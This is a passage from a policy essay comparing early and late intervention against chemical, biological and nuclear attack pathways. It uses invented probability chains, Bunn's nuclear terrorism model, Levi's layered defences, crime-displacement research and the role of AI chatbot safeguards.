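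Information is even harder to get back. Copying a formula leaves the original in place, so the copying may go unnoticed. Whoever copied it can send it to any number of people, and nobody can check that they have all deleted it. This is a good argument for protecting a new formula but a weak one for protecting a formula already in libraries, where a developer can withhold only help in finding and understanding it.

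### The case for acting late

Almost anyone might ask a chatbot about toxins. Renting premises under a false name, buying unusual equipment and lying to the seller about its purpose are much better evidence of what a person is doing. Investigators who wait for this kind of evidence will disturb far fewer innocent people, and judges and juries will find their cases easier to assess.

Another argument for concentrating on the later stages is that the physical work is difficult. Bajema and Zarka point out that a design that works in a simulation may fail in an experiment, and one that works in an experiment may be impossible to make safely and reliably in quantity. The attacker also has to do this work in secret, short of money and time. If most attempts fail at these stages, defenders can concentrate on the few that get through and on the purchases those few have to make.

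Several of Bajema and Zarka's proposals concern the later stages, though they do not recommend waiting. They want stronger nuclear safeguards and export controls, and public health systems that can detect and contain an outbreak whether or not it was deliberate. Kosal complained in 2018 that enthusiasm for prevention had left the military poorly prepared to seize weapons that already existed.

Acting late may leave no second chance. If a developer misses an attacker at the formula stage, a supplier may still notice him, but if the police miss him on the way to the target, nobody else will stop him. Late signals may also be unclear. Bunn warned that making a crude nuclear bomb might involve few people and modest premises, so the work could go undetected. With a biological weapon, the first clear signal might be people falling ill.

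### A chain of chances

A simple model helps compare these arguments. Suppose someone considering an attack has a 0.1 chance of committing to it. If he does, he has a 0.3 chance of getting a formula, then a 0.05 chance of producing the weapon (which here includes getting the materials) and a 0.2 chance of delivering it. Multiplying the four gives 0.0003, or three attacks for every 10,000 people who consider one.

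If AI raised the chance of getting a formula to 0.9 and the chance of production to 0.1, the result would be 0.0018, six times as high. All these figures are invented, including the 10,000 people in the table.

| People who remain after each stage | Without AI | With AI | With AI, formula stage restored to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering an attack | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Commitment | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
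| Formula | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| Production | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| Delivery | 3 | 18 | 6 |

Halving the chance of getting through any one stage halves the number of attacks. In the case with AI, the total falls from 18 to 9 whether half as many people commit themselves or half as many deliveries succeed. Since the same proportional cut prevents the same number of attacks at any stage, the choice between early and late intervention depends on how large a cut defenders can achieve at each stage, and at what cost.

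A larger cut in percentage points can be a smaller cut in proportion. Suppose that a government can afford either a safeguard that lowers the formula chance from 0.9 to 0.6 or a screening scheme that lowers the production chance from 0.1 to 0.05. The safeguard takes off 30 percentage points and the screening only 5, but the screening prevents more attacks because it halves the total, from 18 to 9, while the safeguard cuts it by a third, to 12.

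Safeguards that undo all of AI's help with the formula prevent 12 of the 15 attacks that AI added. Six attacks remain, twice as many as without AI, because AI still helps with production. The formula stage is the best place to act in this example only because the invented figures make AI three times as useful as ordinary sources there, but twice as useful in production. The real trials found much larger gains in computer-based tasks than in the laboratory, so the example is roughly right about where AI helps more.

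The table also shows why the stage of intervention still matters to the people affected. Stopping everyone who is considering an attack requires finding 10,000 people among millions of innocent ones, while intervening at the delivery stage requires finding 90 people who already have a weapon.

### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Bunn's model is a chain of this kind, with more detail at the stage where terrorists get their material. In his worked example, there are two capable groups in the world, and each has a 0.3 chance per year of making a serious attempt. A group can try to steal the material from outside, recruit an insider, buy it on the black market or persuade a government to hand it over.

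| Route | Chance of choosing it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| A government | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, the chance that an attempt obtains the material. Bunn multiplies this by a 0.4 chance of making a working bomb and a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it, which gives each attempt a 0.056 chance of success. With 0.6 attempts a year, the risk of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world is about 3.4 per cent a year and 29 per cent over ten years.

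The four routes are alternatives to one another, which limits what a defender can gain by closing one. If governments made insider theft impossible and the groups that would have tried it did nothing else, the chance of obtaining material would fall from 0.20 to 0.11. If those groups instead spread themselves over the other three routes in the same proportions as before, it would fall only to about 0.16. But every route leads to the same bomb-making stage, so halving the chance of success at that stage would halve the risk, whichever route the material came by.

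Bunn thought governments could do far less at the bomb-making stage than earlier, because they would not know where to look. He recommended a "forward defense", which combined counterterrorism to reduce the number and ability of the groups with a rapid effort to secure or remove the most vulnerable stocks.

In one of Bunn's examples, better security halves the chance that either kind of theft succeeds and cuts the chance of a black market purchase by 40 per cent. It also discourages some groups, so attempts fall by a fifth. The ten-year risk drops from 29 to 14 per cent. In another example, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 per cent less likely to succeed. Bunn made an arithmetical error here, but his model gives a risk of about 15 per cent when the error is corrected. Under these assumptions, acting against the groups reduces the risk almost as much as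 securing the material.

Bunn also thought that the risk of theft came mainly from the worst-protected sites, since terrorists are more likely to choose them and to succeed there. Modest spending at a few sites could therefore greatly reduce the risk. He argued that a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten. The same reasoning applies to AI models, because one capable model without safeguards can undo most of the benefit of safeguards on the others.

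The result is only as reliable as the inputs. Bunn said the risk could not be calculated reliably and that informed estimates of the risk over a decade ranged from 1 to 50 per cent. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called his calculation detailed and plausible but not definitive. Allison (2008), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Terrorism*, put the risk at more than 50 per cent within a decade if governments carried on as they were, but thought feasible measures could reduce it to "nearly zero".

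Twenty years without such an attack are only weak evidence that the risk is below 3.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of 20 years without an attack is about 50 per cent, and at a tenth of that rate it is about 93 per cent, so the record favours the lower rate by only about two to one. Governments have also improved security over those years. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting attacks, because halving one factor roughly halves the risk, whether the risk started at 29 per cent or 3 per cent.

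### Levi on imperfect defences

Allison's best-known argument for concentrating on one stage, which Potter quotes, is "no nuclear material, no nuclear bomb". Levi agreed that securing the material came first, but did not think anyone could secure it perfectly. According to Potter, he compared it with the gold at Fort Knox, which hardly ever moves and whose guards know how much there is. Nuclear material often travels between facilities, and nobody has a reliable figure for the world's stocks.

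Levi wanted several defences, none of which had to be very good, because terrorists have to succeed at every step and can be defeated at any one of them. He called this "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", after the saying that whatever can go wrong will.

His most persuasive example shows why border controls that fail to stop the drug trade might still stop a nuclear plot. According to American government estimates that Potter relays, a shipment of cocaine leaving South America for the United States in 2004 had a 35 to 70 per cent chance of arriving. A smuggler can make up for such losses by sending more shipments, but at the same odds a terrorist group with enough uranium for one bomb would have a 30 to 65 per cent chance of losing it all.

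Barriers can also deter people who never encounter them. Levi thought many terrorist groups would risk their members' lives, but not in operations likely to fail. He therefore liked sting operations in which officers pose as sellers of nuclear material, because they make every real buyer wonder whether the seller is an officer. He was more doubtful about governments buying up the material, which might attract new thieves and suppliers.

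Potter found this sound but thought Levi had sketched parts of an argument instead of making a full one. Levi did not specify which of the less extreme threats deserved attention, and he largely ignored the thousands of small nuclear weapons in Russian and American arsenals. Potter added that things can go wrong for governments too, and that a badly conceived foreign policy can strengthen terrorists.

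The cocaine comparison also depends on the terrorists having one load that they cannot easily replace, and this limit matters more for AI. Someone asking a chatbot for a formula loses nothing when it refuses and can ask again a minute later. Imperfect defences are therefore more likely to work in combination at stages where an attempt uses up something scarce, such as material, money or a trusted accomplice.

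### When one skill opens several doors

The chain model treats the stages as independent, which they seldom are. In the column without AI, 300 of the 1,000 committed people can get a formula. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 have the skill to produce the weapon. If skill is unrelated to finding a formula, 15 of the 300 will be skilled, as in the table. But skilled people are also the most likely to find a formula and understand it. If all 50 are among the 300, 50 people get through production and 10 attacks succeed instead of 3.

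This changes the value of a safeguard as well as the total. If AI gave a formula to another 600 people who couldn't use it, and helped with nothing else, it would add no attacks, and safeguards that withheld the formula would prevent none. This case is unrealistic, but it shows that barriers to information are most valuable when some of the people they stop could have done the practical work.

Bunn expected some groups to respond to better security by recruiting more people, buying better weapons and planning more carefully. They could then overcome a guard post designed to stop a handful of intruders. But a larger conspiracy is easier to discover, so he considered intelligence work a natural complement to physical security. If nobody is looking for the conspiracy, the extra recruits only help the attackers.

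### When people try again

The chain model gives each person one attempt. Suppose instead that an attacker succeeds with chance *p* each time he tries, and that after each failure the authorities catch him with chance *d*. If they don't, he tries again under the same conditions. His chance of eventual success, *E*, is the chance that he succeeds now plus the chance that he fails, escapes and succeeds later:

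*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*E*

Solving for *E* gives *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

| Chance of success per try | Never caught | Caught after 20% of failures | Caught after 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Without detection, a barrier only delays a persistent attacker, who eventually succeeds however good it is. Halving his chance of success per try only doubles the average number of tries he needs, from 10 to 20. With detection, the same improvement cuts his chance of ever succeeding by nearly half. Blocking and detection are therefore much more effective together than separately.

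Delay can still be useful. If each try takes three months, doubling the average number of tries from ten to twenty adds two and a half years, during which the attacker may run out of money or defenders may improve. He may also lose interest. In the formula, a 20 per cent chance that he gives up for good after each failure has the same effect as a 20 per cent chance of arrest.

In reality *p* changes. People learn from failure, as the beginners in the laboratory trial evidently did when they repeated a task, and AI may help them learn faster. People can also run out of supplies, though Aum Shinrikyo had enough money to keep trying for years.

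The two models also fit two sayings about terrorism. The Phoenix, introducing an interview with Levi, recalled the IRA's message after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in 1984, that it had to be lucky only once and she would have to be lucky always. Levi's book reverses this, because terrorists must be lucky at every step of a single nuclear plot. Both can be true, since a long chain of steps makes each plot unlikely to succeed, but a group that survives its failures can begin another.

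The chance of detection differs greatly between stages. If a model on the attacker's own computer refuses a question, nobody else can see the refusal, so *d* is close to zero. If a commercial chatbot refuses, it leaves a record, which helps only if somebody reads it and acts. A supplier that refuses an order can report a name and address. This is one of the better arguments for physical controls, and also for investigating repeated refusals by a chatbot.

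### Do blocked criminals go elsewhere?

An attacker who fails can also change his method. Criminologists call this displacement, and they have studied it for decades because it could make most crime prevention pointless. Crime can move to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. The opposite, called diffusion of benefits, can also happen, where crime falls even outside the area a measure was meant to protect.

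*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) found displacement in about a quarter of 572 checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks these down by type. Criminals moved to a different target in 33 per cent of the checks that looked for this, to a different offence in 26 per cent and to a different method in 22 per cent. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024), which examined 17 systematic reviews, also found that measures aimed at particular places do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas.

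These findings are less reassuring about a persistent attacker. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, highly motivated offenders are more likely than opportunists to look for another opportunity or learn a new skill. But offenders prefer places and methods they know, so even a determined attacker may hesitate to start again with bacteria if he has trained only in chemistry. Researchers can also miss displacement when criminals move to offences that few people report.

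Research on terrorism is more relevant to the question. American airports introduced metal detectors and passenger screening in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention measures, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. Airport screening was followed by about six fewer hijackings per unit of time, but also about seven more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations. The overall change in attacks was not statistically significant.

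This looks like displacement that wiped out the gain, but it could be a coincidence, since terrorism was changing for many other reasons in the 1970s. The numbers count attacks, not deaths, so they do not show which mix of attacks was worse. The screening clearly did reduce hijackings. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found that people were less likely to attempt new hijackings once metal detectors and police at checkpoints had made capture more certain. That agrees with the retry model, in which much of the effect comes from the chance of being caught.

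Later studies reach different conclusions about how terrorists adapt. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall's *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (2018) tested whether tighter security in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had pushed terrorists towards American targets abroad, and found no support for this. But the same researchers' *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020) found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone had risen from 23 to about 64 per cent. Without Iraq and Afghanistan the rise was 18 points, so much of it came from the two wars. University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* describes another study, covering 1970 to 2001, in which attacks on protected aviation and diplomatic targets did not become deadlier.

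This evidence gives only weak support to any firm rule about when to intervene. In *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2018) found much support for reducing terrorists' opportunities but called for more research on displacement and adaptation. Public Safety Canada publishes a harsher judgement, that almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures exist and that some measures may make matters worse.

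A barrier that covers a whole class of CBRN weapon, such as control of fissile material, is less vulnerable to displacement than one that covers a single source of information, such as a chatbot, because the attacker has to switch to a different kind of weapon to get around it.

### Intent and capability

Bajema and Zarka argue that a threat requires both capability and intent. They call intent the "linchpin" and complain that writers on AI neglect it.

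Their best evidence is that information useful for biological weapons has become easier to get over the past three decades, yet few non-state actors have moved from interest to action. They want any threat assessment to connect a particular actor with a particular weapon and a purpose it would serve. A group that wants to hold territory, for example, has little use for a disease that could infect its own supporters.

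In the chain model, intent is the first stage, with a probability of 0.1. Halving that probability has the same effect as halving the probability of production, so intent is no more decisive than any other stage. Bajema and Zarka are right that the world would be safe if nobody wanted these weapons, however capable AI became, but it would also be safe if nobody could make them.

Few people have tried to make biological weapons, perhaps because few want to, or perhaps because those who would like to assume they can't. The historical record does not separate these two explanations very well. Access to information has improved, but that is a weak test because materials and practical skill remained hard to get. If AI made the whole task look feasible, some of the people who had assumed they couldn't do it might try.

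Intent may therefore depend partly on capability. Bunn allowed for this by assuming that better nuclear security would reduce the number of attempts as well as their chance of success. In the example with AI, if easier production also raises the chance of commitment from 0.1 to 0.15, the number of attacks per 10,000 people rises from 18 to 27. Barriers to production have the opposite effect, so part of their benefit appears earlier, as fewer people commit to an attack.

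Intent is also the hardest stage to observe. A government can count centrifuges and a supplier can check a licence, but an AI developer that tries to infer murderous intent from conversations will mostly flag innocent people. Concentrating on intent makes most sense where the actors are few and already known, which describes governments and some organised groups much better than chatbot users.

### Novices, expert groups and states

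The best place to act differs between attackers because different obstacles stop them.

| Attacker | Main obstacle | Most promising places to act | Least useful barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Practical skill | AI help with the formula and with production; purchases | Controls on specialist institutions |
| Expert group | Materials and secrecy | Purchases, recruitment and insider access | Refusal to repeat a known formula |
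| State | The political decision; for nuclear weapons, also material | Treaties, sanctions, deterrence and inspections | Safeguards on public chatbots |

A developer can cut the risk from a novice by a large proportion with little effort. In the invented example, lowering his chance of getting the formula from 0.9 back to 0.3 removes two-thirds of the risk, and a novice is the attacker least able to replace the missing help. If he does reach the laboratory, he will also fail often, which gives suppliers and neighbours repeated chances to notice him. However, he can use an open-weight model instead, so the developer's early barrier needs to be backed by physical controls.

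An expert group probably has the formula already. If its chance of getting one is 0.95 with or without AI, even a perfect safeguard on known formulas changes almost nothing. Detection after failure also works less well against skilled people, because they fail less often. In the retry model, a group that succeeds in half of its attempts still has a 67 per cent chance of eventually succeeding if the authorities catch it after half of its failures. The authorities need to find such a group before its first serious attempt, while it is recruiting, buying materials or taking them from an employer. Trusted access to AI matters here mainly because it leaves a record and may limit help with new designs.

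Nobody can arrest a state, and other governments may discover its secret weapons programme and still be unable to end it. Barriers therefore mostly delay the programme, as inspections and sanctions did with North Korea. Whether the delay helps depends on whether the government changes its mind. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and negotiation. Bajema and Zarka also note that several nuclear-armed states are already testing or using AI in early warning and targeting. Pathway defeat cannot address that danger, because those states acquired their nuclear weapons long ago.

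A state could also supply terrorists, which would let them skip most of the pathway. Bunn thought this extremely unlikely in all but a few circumstances, because a government would be handing its most powerful weapon to people it could not control and would risk overwhelming retaliation if the weapon were traced back. He therefore wanted the United States to convince other governments that it could trace nuclear material after an attack. Although the tracing would happen at the end of the pathway, a government that expected it might decide not to supply terrorists in the first place.
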